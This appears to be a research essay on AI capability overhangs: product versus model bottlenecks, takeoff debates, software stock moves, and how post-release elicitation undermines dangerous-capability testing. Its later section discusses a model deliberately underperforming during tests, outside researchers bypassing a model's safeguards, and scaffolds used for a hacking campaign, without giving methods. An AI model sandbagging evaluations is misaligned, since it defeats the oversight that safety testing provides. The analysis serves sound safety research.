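Existing products can also be less helpful than they feel. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers to do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

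These programmers were already using a popular product, so a missing product can't be the whole explanation. The models often produced code that needed a lot of checking and correction, and the programmers already knew their large projects very well. More practice with Cursor might have helped some of them, so adoption may still have been part of the problem.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time, programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because some programmers refused to join a study that might require them to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Models and coding tools had both improved since the first trial, so the change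 in results doesn't show which mattered more.

The first trial also casts some doubt on other evidence of unused ability. The time savings in OpenAI's survey are workers' own estimates, and METR's programmers couldn't tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Cherny's belief that models can do much more than products allow is a feeling too, though a similar feeling he had earlier led to Claude Code.

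### Changing only the product, or only the model

If products are the obstacle, a better product should help people a great deal even when it runs an old model, and a new model in an old product should make little difference. If models are the obstacle, a new model should help even in an old product, and redesigning the product should achieve little.

Cowork put much the same agent as Claude Code in an ordinary window, so it comes close to changing only the product. The GPT-5 router is a weaker example because the model changed at the same time, but a better model can't explain why people who had never selected a reasoning model suddenly began using one. In both cases the product brought an existing ability to more people, as the first explanation predicts.

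The Remote Labor Index comes close to isolating the effect of changing the model. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same desktop and the same kind of critic, and the number of successful projects rose from 20 with Opus 4.8 to 38 with Fable 5. However, Fable 5 had three times the budget, mainly because its tokens cost more, so the model was not the only difference. In a smaller example, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI had a use for this ability as soon as the model was good enough, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

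Each explanation therefore fits some tasks much better than others:

| Task | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions to a chatbot | Awkward product, then waiting time and cost | Use of reasoning jumped when ChatGPT chose the model |
| Organising files and making slides | Product, until Cowork | Some customers were already using Claude Code for this |
| Simple charts | Model, until Fable 5.1 | Epoch AI began automating the work once the model could do it |
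| Work on large, familiar programs | Model, at least in early 2025 | METR's programmers were slower with AI |
| Freelance design, architecture and video | Model | Fable 5 failed on most projects despite an elaborate setup |
| Planning research and interpreting results | Model | No model met Epoch AI's standard |
| Physics experiments | Equipment and skilled staff | Scott's account |

Nobody has measured total unused ability, and OpenAI's sevenfold ratio is not an estimate of it. A better estimate would take the work a model can do to an acceptable standard and subtract the work people already give it. Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index, so its unused ability there is at most those 38, minus any of that kind that clients already give to AI. Completing the other 202 would require a better model, or a way to get more out of Fable 5 than a well-funded team of researchers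 did. Even the 38 would be hard to sell as a product unless someone could tell in advance which projects the model would complete.

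## Do overhangs make AI's impact arrive in steps?

If a new product gives people access to two years of improvements in AI models all at once, its effects might arrive as a step, a large and sudden rise compared with the previous trend. If products keep up with models, or people adopt new products slowly, the effects should be more gradual. Gradual change can still be fast, but it gives a society more warning.

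### A simple model

Suppose the ability of AI models grows steadily by *g* points a month and products catch up completely every *T* months. Just before each new product, the overhang is *g* × *T* points, so the product raises the ability available to the public by that amount. If *g* is 1, the public gains 24 points over two years, in one step if *T* is 24 or in twelve steps of 2 points if *T* is 2.

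Available ability has no effect until people use it. Suppose users take an average of *D* months to adopt each improvement, and those who haven't yet adopted it have the same chance of doing so every month. The ability in use then grows fastest just after a product comes out and slowest just before the next one. If the products come out *T* months apart, the fastest growth rate is e^(*T*/*D*) times the slowest.

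| Time between products | Average adoption delay | Step in available ability | Monthly growth in use just before a release | Monthly growth in use just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 24 points | 0.07 points | 4.1 points |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2 points | 0.84 points | 1.18 points |
| 2 years | 20 years | 24 points | 0.95 points | 1.05 points |
| 2 months | 20 years | 2 points | 0.996 points | 1.004 points |

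Use rises in a clear step only in the first row, where growth jumps from almost nothing to four times its average. When adoption takes 20 years, even a 24-point release hardly changes the trend, because most people are still adopting much older improvements.

Shorter delays don't guarantee smaller steps, because the growth rate *g* can rise while the delay *T* falls. METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026. At that rate, products that lagged by two years would release a hundredfold increase in task length at once, compared with about 50% for a two-month lag. The horizon would now double during a four-month wait like the one for Claude Code.

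### One chatbot or a hundred products

Steps in separate products tend to average out. Imagine 100 equally important products, each of which catches up every two years on its own schedule. In a typical month, about four of them catch up and gain 24 points each, which raises the average across all 100 by about 1 point. The rise varies by chance, but in most months it is between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Doctors might get a large step in March and architects another in July, while the rise across the whole economy is fairly smooth.

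If everybody uses the same general product, the average stays flat for 23 months and then jumps by 24 points. ChatGPT comes close to this, because a single change can affect hundreds of millions of people and almost every subject they ask about. For example, the use of reasoning jumped after OpenAI introduced its router.

Different products may also improve together because they run on the same model. Cursor and Manus both relied heavily on Claude, so a better Claude could improve both in the same week. Having many products on the market therefore smooths out AI's impact less than it would if they improved independently.

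### The drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a reason to expect a large step in AI's impact. He wrote that models learn impressive raw abilities but are "hobbled" in ways that limit their practical value. He used "unhobbling" to mean fixing this with post-training, step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds and longer contexts. Most of these fixes address elicitation overhang, though some also require a better product. As an example, he cited METR's results for one GPT-4 base model on agent tasks. It scored 5% with no post-training, 20% in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with later post-training, tools and scaffolding.

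Aschenbrenner thought three more improvements could turn a chatbot into something like a colleague. The model would need to learn about its employer, as a new hire does in the first month, use a computer as a person does, and think for much longer. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought, equivalent to a few minutes of his own thinking, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, reads its documents, messages its staff and completes projects that take weeks.

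To use weaker models, companies have to change their procedures and build software around them, which takes a lot of tedious work. A drop-in AI worker would need much less of this. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that such a worker would arrive before companies had finished integrating the weaker models, so that "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous".

This changes the simple model's assumption that the adoption delay is always the same. Suppose companies take ten years on average to integrate an ordinary AI tool, and a drop-in worker becomes available after three. By then, only about 26% of companies will have integrated the tool (1 − e^(−3/10)). If the other 74% can adopt the drop-in worker within months, they benefit from both generations at nearly the same time.

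Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that companies deliberately wait, though some have reason to. Spotify's judge was useful until better models replaced it, but a company that expected such work to become obsolete within six months might reasonably decide not to start it.

Reasoning models, agents that could use a computer, and Cowork have so far supplied the missing pieces at different times. Each was useful enough to sell, which spread out some of the gain that Aschenbrenner thought might arrive all at once. But no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees in late 2026, so the drop-in worker still hasn't arrived. Companies might still adopt it much faster than its predecessors.

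### Thresholds in reliability

A steady improvement in accuracy can also cause a sudden improvement in usefulness, because errors compound over a long job and a customer who can stop checking the work saves a lot of money. Suppose a correct legal answer is worth $100, a lawyer can check it for $75, an uncaught mistake costs $5,000, and running the model costs almost nothing.

A checked answer is worth $3.50 on average if the model is right 78.5% of the time and $23.50 if it is right 98.5% of the time. At 98.5%, an unchecked answer is worth the same as a checked one, because the expected cost of mistakes equals the $75 cost of checking. At 99.5%, the expected cost of mistakes falls to $25 and an unchecked answer is worth $74.50. That last point of accuracy adds $51, compared with $20 for the previous 20 points.

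The gain is steep but gradual, because nothing special happens at exactly 98.5%. Customers also lose different amounts from a mistake, so they stop checking at different times. Jobs differ in length too. To go from jobs of 10 steps to jobs of 1,000 at the same overall success rate, the error rate per step has to halve between six and seven times. That would take nearly seven years at one halving a year, or two years at the pace of METR's recent doublings.

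### Would somebody fill the gap sooner?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, made an influential argument against sudden jumps. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since long before language models. They were debating the arrival of extremely powerful AI, but much of the argument also applies to products.

Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody can usually build it earlier, and has a strong incentive to if it would be nearly as valuable. If a company could make a fortune from a system next year, a rival would be willing to sell a slightly weaker one this year. AI's effects should therefore build up through a series of weaker systems.

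A gradual takeoff can still be fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. Alexander also reports that Christiano gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

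For product overhang, the argument is that competition keeps *T* short. If a missing product would earn $10 million a month, whoever launches it six months sooner earns an extra $60 million, and the API lets many developers try. The history of coding tools fits this quite well. In 2021 Christiano predicted poor coding assistants followed by slightly less poor ones. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code then took on progressively larger jobs, and each had many paying users.

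Yudkowsky replied that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the impact. He asked which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. He also gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing at 1.001, so a small change in the design has a very large effect.

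ChatGPT supports Yudkowsky's point about predecessors, because InstructGPT was similar but had reached far less than a tenth as many people as ChatGPT eventually did. Competition had failed partly because of OpenAI's rules on chatbots. Christiano's view allows for some of this, because he expected faster improvement in areas that had received little investment. General chatbots were such an area in 2022 but certainly not in 2026.

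He also accepted that a jump was very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and later began to do so. The accumulated gains could then arrive suddenly. Deliberately withholding a product creates a smaller version of the same situation. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models could produce a larger step when it ends, unless rivals have released similar models by then.

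### Why output may stay smooth anyway

Even if products arrive in large steps, organisations may adopt them slowly. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, how fast AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, how fast its effects grow in a particular field. Impact takeoff depends much more on people's decisions about deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to be gradual, think instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. AI as Normal Technology points out that institutions may need new laws or agreement among many parties before they can change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not replacing it.

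They also report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't holding it back, because earlier technologies have already made those parts efficient. Suppose drafting takes 20% of the time needed to agree a contract, and negotiation and approval take the rest. If AI makes drafting instant, the whole process is only 20% shorter, and making the drafts better or cheaper after that cannot shorten it further. They add that competitors in law and scientific research may use the time they save to do more work against each other. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, AI use doubles with little benefit to anyone.

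Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. For example, cutting a vaccine's design time from a day to an hour would help little because trials and approval take most of the time. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend while AI had to work through existing institutions. But he also expected a sudden break, with catastrophic results, once AI became powerful enough to bypass them. He, Narayanan and Kapoor would all predict smooth output growth before that point, so we can't use it to tell which view is right.

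The drop-in worker challenges the slow-adoption argument more directly, because it could join meetings and use the same software as everyone else, and so might need no new procedures. Still, a hospital could not let it prescribe drugs without settling who was legally responsible, and a company that used one might be held back by its managers. Software companies can test much of the work automatically and face fewer legal barriers, so they could plausibly see a step years before hospitals do.

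### What ChatGPT changed, and how much sooner

The public's beliefs about AI can also lag behind reality, but they can catch up much faster than organisations can. In an online discussion in early 2023, Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such a large effect because people hadn't noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. The chatbot was easy to try, so many people found out at the same time. He thought public perception would have caught up soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

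A critic in the same discussion thought ChatGPT had made a bigger difference, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect as equivalent to $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but the two then found that they meant different things by AI investment. The critic included spending inside large technology companies, and his very rough estimate of the total for 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to 2% to 5% of that total.

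They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought that more of the new money would go directly towards AGI and that the race might be hard to slow down. Both estimates are informal, with no data behind the conversion from dollars to weeks.

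If Christiano was right about GPT-4, ChatGPT led the public to discover what models could do about three and a half months sooner. The step was much larger than that, because people were catching up on two and a half years of progress since GPT-3. So a product can cause a large step but make little difference to the situation a year later. Waiting for GPT-4 would have made the step bigger, as Altman had feared.

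But GPT-4 might not have had the same reception without ChatGPT. By the time GPT-4 was released in March 2023, many people already had a ChatGPT account, journalists were paying close attention, and competitors were preparing their own chatbots. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January, although it already knew about GPT-4. Google had announced its Bard chatbot two weeks after Microsoft's announcement.

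Spending on hardware rose sharply too. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported $3.8 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended just before ChatGPT's launch, $4.3 billion for the quarter to April 2023, and $10.3 billion for the next one. The last increase counts as a step, and it came within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. GPT-4 came out in the same period, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

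### The fall in software shares

Another apparent step came in early 2026, when investors decided that AI agents might replace a lot of business software. On 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Cowork to fields such as law, sales, finance and marketing. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* counts 11 of them at launch. A company could, for example, connect Claude to its customer database and teach it the steps of its sales process. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reported that some investors saw the tool as a potential replacement for widely used business products.

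| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Software shares begin a run of daily losses |
| 30 January | Anthropic releases the Cowork plug-ins |
| 3 February | The S&P 500 software and services index falls nearly 4% |
| 20 February | Anthropic unveils a security tool, and shares in security software companies fall |
| 24 February | Anthropic announces links to products from Salesforce, Intuit and others |
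| April | The software index reaches its low, more than 26% below late January |
| 6 October | The index reaches its highest level since November 2025 |
| Late November | The index is slightly down for the year |

*Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* puts the loss on 3 February at more than $285 billion. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, fell 16% and LegalZoom nearly 20%. By the next day, the losses since 28 January had reached about $830 billion, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*. The plug-ins can't have caused all of those losses, because some came before the plug-ins and software shares had already been under pressure for months.

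Hardly anyone can have replaced their software in those few days, since the plug-ins were still a research preview for paying users. But a share's price depends on profits expected far into the future, so it can fall long before any customer leaves. Suppose investors require a return of 9% a year and expect a company's profits to grow by 5% a year indefinitely. A standard formula values the company at 1 / (0.09 − 0.05), or 25 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 3.6%, the value falls to 18.5 times, a drop of 26%. A small change in beliefs about the next few decades is enough to explain the whole fall in the software index. Share prices can therefore move suddenly even when slow adoption makes use and output change gradually.

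Some analysts thought at the time that investors had overreacted. S&P Global quoted Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, who called the market's doomsday scenario "extremely overblown" because many customers would not risk their data on an early switch to AI. The recovery supported his view. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported that analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% by October. The index was then up 5% for the year.

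Individual stocks varied widely around the average, however. In late November, Herbert (2026) reported in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic, that Salesforce and Adobe were each down more than 30% for the year and Intuit 58%. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89%. Investors had sold security shares when Anthropic launched its security tool in February, but AI-driven attacks later increased interest in them. One of the partnerships Anthropic announced in February was with Intuit.

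February's prices were therefore a poor guide to which companies would suffer, even if investors were right that some would. The recovery doesn't settle whether AI will hurt software companies in the longer term. One strategist told Jose that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data-centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat to them.

The timing still suggests that products can change beliefs in a way that models alone do not. Claude Opus 4.5 had been available since November 2025, and programmers had used it in Claude Code for two months. The plug-ins gave investors a list of business departments where the same kind of agent might work. Anyone who had followed the models closely should have learned little from that list, so the episode looks partly like a smaller version of ChatGPT's launch.

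### Use, revenue and output

AI use rises in steps on some measures and smoothly on others. The use of reasoning in ChatGPT jumped within days, but the share of American work hours assisted by AI took almost two years to rise by about half. Many new models and several new kinds of agent came out in that time. Workers in different occupations presumably adopted them at different times, as one would expect from the example of the 100 products.

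Company-wide revenue has grown very fast without an obvious jump. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Yearly figures would hide a step that took only a few months. Claude Code's revenue in its first year looks more like a step, but some of that money would otherwise have gone to other coding tools.

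The broad economic figures showed no clear step by the spring of 2026. Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was average and unemployment was still below 5%. Even radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, had rising employment and wages. But overall unemployment can stay low while companies hire fewer people in particular occupations, so it isn't a sensitive test of AI's effect on jobs.

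Growth figures may not be sensitive enough either. By workers' estimates, the share of work hours that AI saved rose by only 0.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2026. If they had turned all the extra time into output, it would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth. Ordinary economic changes can easily hide an effect of that size. The time saved would have to rise about three times as fast to add a full point to annual growth, and even then economists might need several years to distinguish the effect from strong growth in the rest of the economy.

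## What do abilities found after release mean for safety testing?

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and many have promised extra precautions if a model crosses a set threshold. But a test can only measure the abilities that testers manage to draw out. If users later find a better prompt or build a better harness, a model may cross the threshold months after its release without further training.

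Suppose a company plans to add stronger protections to any model that can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its testers get a new model to solve 40%, so the company releases it with ordinary protections. A year later, someone with a better scaffold gets it to solve 55%. The testers correctly measured what they could get the model to do, but the risk depended on what anyone would get it to do while it was available.

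Success on such a test proves that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers used a poor method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They think evaluations are useful for judging some kinds of misuse if the evaluators try hard enough, but don't want them to be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe.

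Companies have used low benchmark scores as rough upper bounds on what a model can do. If a model fails almost every task on a hard benchmark, a better prompt probably won't make it dangerous. This argument works only with benchmarks that the best models still fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that researchers kept building harder ones for this purpose, but that by early 2026 models were solving so many of METR's time-horizon tasks that the results no longer showed the limit of their abilities. METR has since added much longer tasks, which will help until models can solve those too.

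### How much can testers miss?

One precaution is to leave a safety margin by acting while a model's score is still some way below the threshold. METR (2024) tried to estimate how large the margin should be, using 195 tasks such as repairing a broken server and answering hard science questions. In these results, which Aschenbrenner cited, GPT-4's score rose from 5% before post-training to 20% at release and nearly 40% with later improvements.

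OpenAI's June 2023 update accounted for much of the later rise, since the updated model scored 30% with METR's simplest scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick one. These changes raised the score only to 38%, and the 8-point gain could have been due to chance.

About 10 of the 18 points gained after GPT-4's release therefore came from OpenAI's own updates, which a company can test before release. The other 8 came from outsiders, and a safety margin has to cover such gains.

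METR warned that its estimate of the gains could be too high or too low. It had favoured tasks on which agents like these were likely to differ, which may have exaggerated the gains. But it could train the model further only through OpenAI's limited service, so someone who stole the weights might achieve more. Dangerous tasks may also leave more room for improvement than the ordinary ones that OpenAI had already trained for. Other testers can easily do worse than METR did. AutoGPT scored noticeably lower than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

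A good estimate of the average gain is not enough to set the margin. Suppose the threshold is 50% and testers expect later methods to add 8 points. If the company acts at 42%, there is about an even chance that later methods will push the model past the threshold. *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, an online discussion, raises the possibility of using the 95% upper bound of a forecast, since nobody can guarantee what future techniques will achieve. If the forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, that bound is 8 + 1.645 × 4, or about 15 points, so the company should act at 35%.

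### Is the elicitation overhang growing?

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, started a debate on the forum LessWrong in 2025 with the post *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. He argued that companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one, so they leave many abilities undiscovered. Safety policies often rely on red lines, which are abilities that should trigger a halt or stronger protections. If testers underestimate a model, its real abilities may be far beyond a red line by the time they see it reach one.

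Alfour also thought that a pause in training might expose the overhang, because researchers would have time to explore existing models. But any technique that reveals a hidden ability in advance also makes the model more capable.

Another writer on the forum argued that researchers have not explored a model thoroughly since the years after 2018, when thousands of them worked on BERT, an early Google language model. Companies now replace a base model after a little under a year. The writer doubted that anyone could currently disprove even an extreme claim. One example was that a strong team with four years and a tenth of the original pretraining compute could get today's models to automate 95% of AI research tasks. A critic replied that researchers could get a fairly good idea of whether such claims are true by extrapolating from existing trends.

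In the most detailed reply to Alfour's post, a commenter guessed instead that the elicitation overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning now draws out much of what a model can do on the kinds of tasks it trains on. Models may still underperform on messy work whose results are hard to check. To limit this uncertainty, the commenter suggested that testers could look at how well a model does on the tasks it trained for and cautiously assume that, with better elicitation, it could do messy tasks equally well.

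The same commenter thought that spending vast amounts on computation, perhaps as much as human wages or more, might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months. At the late-2026 growth rate of METR's time horizons, task length increases threefold in 6 months and tenfold in 12. Few businesses would pay so much for a result that will be cheap a year later, but a government or a well-funded criminal group might.

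Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, but his main point was that people consistently underestimate it. To rule out a danger, evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than both today's engineers and those of the next two, five or ten years. Testers can underestimate the overhang even if it is shrinking.

A good test, suggested by one participant, is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the best possible elicitation. A strong team could take each old model, apply the latest prompts, harnesses and light training, and compare the result with the model's score at release. If newer models gain more than older ones did over the same period, the overhang is growing. The team would need to include messy tasks, because the least certain part of the reply to Alfour is its assumption that models do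 no better on these than on the tasks they trained for.

The evidence from programming favours the reply. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench almost tenfold in 2024, but a participant in the debate pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a command line, compared with 74% in a better setup. However, a score of 67% can't rise tenfold, and companies have worked harder on programming than on almost anything else. Another participant thought that agents in a simulated vending business made mistakes mainly because nobody had put as much effort into their scaffolds as Anthropic had put into Claude Code.

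Biology and hacking matter more for danger thresholds, but there is less evidence about them. Even the commenter who thought the overhang was stable found it plausible that a decent amount of work could make models considerably more helpful to someone making a bioweapon.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning counts as elicitation. According to Epoch AI, scaling up reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before, no matter how much computation they used when run. If the training adds new abilities, higher scores don't show that it is reducing an overhang.

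A model might also deliberately hold back during a test. Testers can train it on examples of people doing the task and see whether it then succeeds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says this could fail if the model would do better with a strategy no human would use, or if it needs more examples than the testers have. How well elicitation works is, in its words, "a messy empirical question".

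### Improvements that come from outside the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training, and describes three main kinds.

| Gain | What people add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computation for each answer | With a new way of using extra computation, a small Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini |
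| Systems gain | Tools, scaffolds or training for a narrow use | With a code browser and a debugger, Google's Big Sleep agent found a software flaw that nobody had known about |
| Asset gain | Restricted data, equipment or expertise | A government could give a model its secret list of software vulnerabilities |

Goemans and colleagues think these gains weaken rules that depend on a model's tested abilities. Such rules work best when a few rich companies control all the dangerous models and can find the dangers before release. Scaffolds cost less than pretraining, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published. Stronger models can also use more complicated scaffolds, so developers must anticipate more possibilities. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code for a spying campaign.

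Extra computation also helps weaker models catch up. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A criminal may therefore not need to bypass the protections on the best model, because a weaker, unprotected model given more computation may be good enough.

The case for asset gains is weaker. The data and equipment are secret, so outsiders can't measure how much they add, and only the few organisations that hold them can benefit. Goemans and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson and colleagues that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, but that study's individual estimates are unreliable.

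Critics could object that base models still limit what any scaffold or amount of computation can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, used a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that model testing remains important and want other rules to complement it. They answer that even if the best model sets the maximum capability, gains from outside the model raise the minimum available to everyone, so more people can do harm. This argument is convincing for hacking, where the number of capable attackers matters a great deal, but less so for dangers that only the most capable systems could pose. For those dangers, the base model is still the best thing to test.

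### Testing for a particular attacker

Because nobody can find the most a model could ever do, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get it to do in a given time. A company might hire three skilled programmers and test what they can get the model to do in two months with $50,000 of computing. The result becomes outdated when somebody publishes a better technique, so the company needs to repeat the test.

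Developers can watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for such techniques and retest models already on sale. They can also work with outside testers and governments, which may have skills or secret data that developers lack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires post-market monitoring, or continuing to look for risks after release.

Monitoring is most useful when the developer can still act on the results. After researchers at Amazon got round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic was able to add a classifier that blocked their technique because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the case for a large safety margin is much stronger for open-weight models.

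Goemans and colleagues think a company that builds a coding agent on another company's model should share responsibility for testing if the agent is far more capable than the model alone. The agent may then need its own safety test even if the model has already passed one. Most products add little to what a model can do and wouldn't need a separate test, but regulators might struggle to identify the few that would.

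Cloud companies could look for customers who combine suspicious requests with unusually heavy computing, but this raises serious privacy problems, and a dangerous job may not use enough computing to stand out. Society can also make itself harder to attack. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, which would obstruct someone making a biological weapon no matter which model helped them.

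### A warning before Mythos

Goemans and colleagues also propose forecasting, though they admit that companies can't yet rely on it for important safety decisions. Anthropic's experience before Claude Mythos suggests one way to do it. Clark said in April 2026 that his company had seen existing models could be trained to specialise in cybersecurity. According to Washington Technology, this was why the company expected its next very large model to have such abilities without special elicitation.

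If that pattern is common, the abilities specialists can elicit from one model with effort are an early warning of what ordinary users will get easily from the next. The change matters for safety because some attackers lack the skill to elicit a hidden ability, but anyone can use one that a model readily shows. Thorough elicitation would then be worth doing even when the current model turns out to be safe, because it would give the company time to prepare protections for the next one.

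Clark gave this account after Mythos had confirmed his forecast, and a failed forecast would have attracted less attention. He also said that Mythos had surpassed every benchmark researchers tried on it, even early in its development. Anthropic could predict that the model would be good at hacking, but could not tell from those benchmarks how good. The company gave Mythos only to selected companies at first, so fewer people could discover abilities that the benchmarks had not measured.
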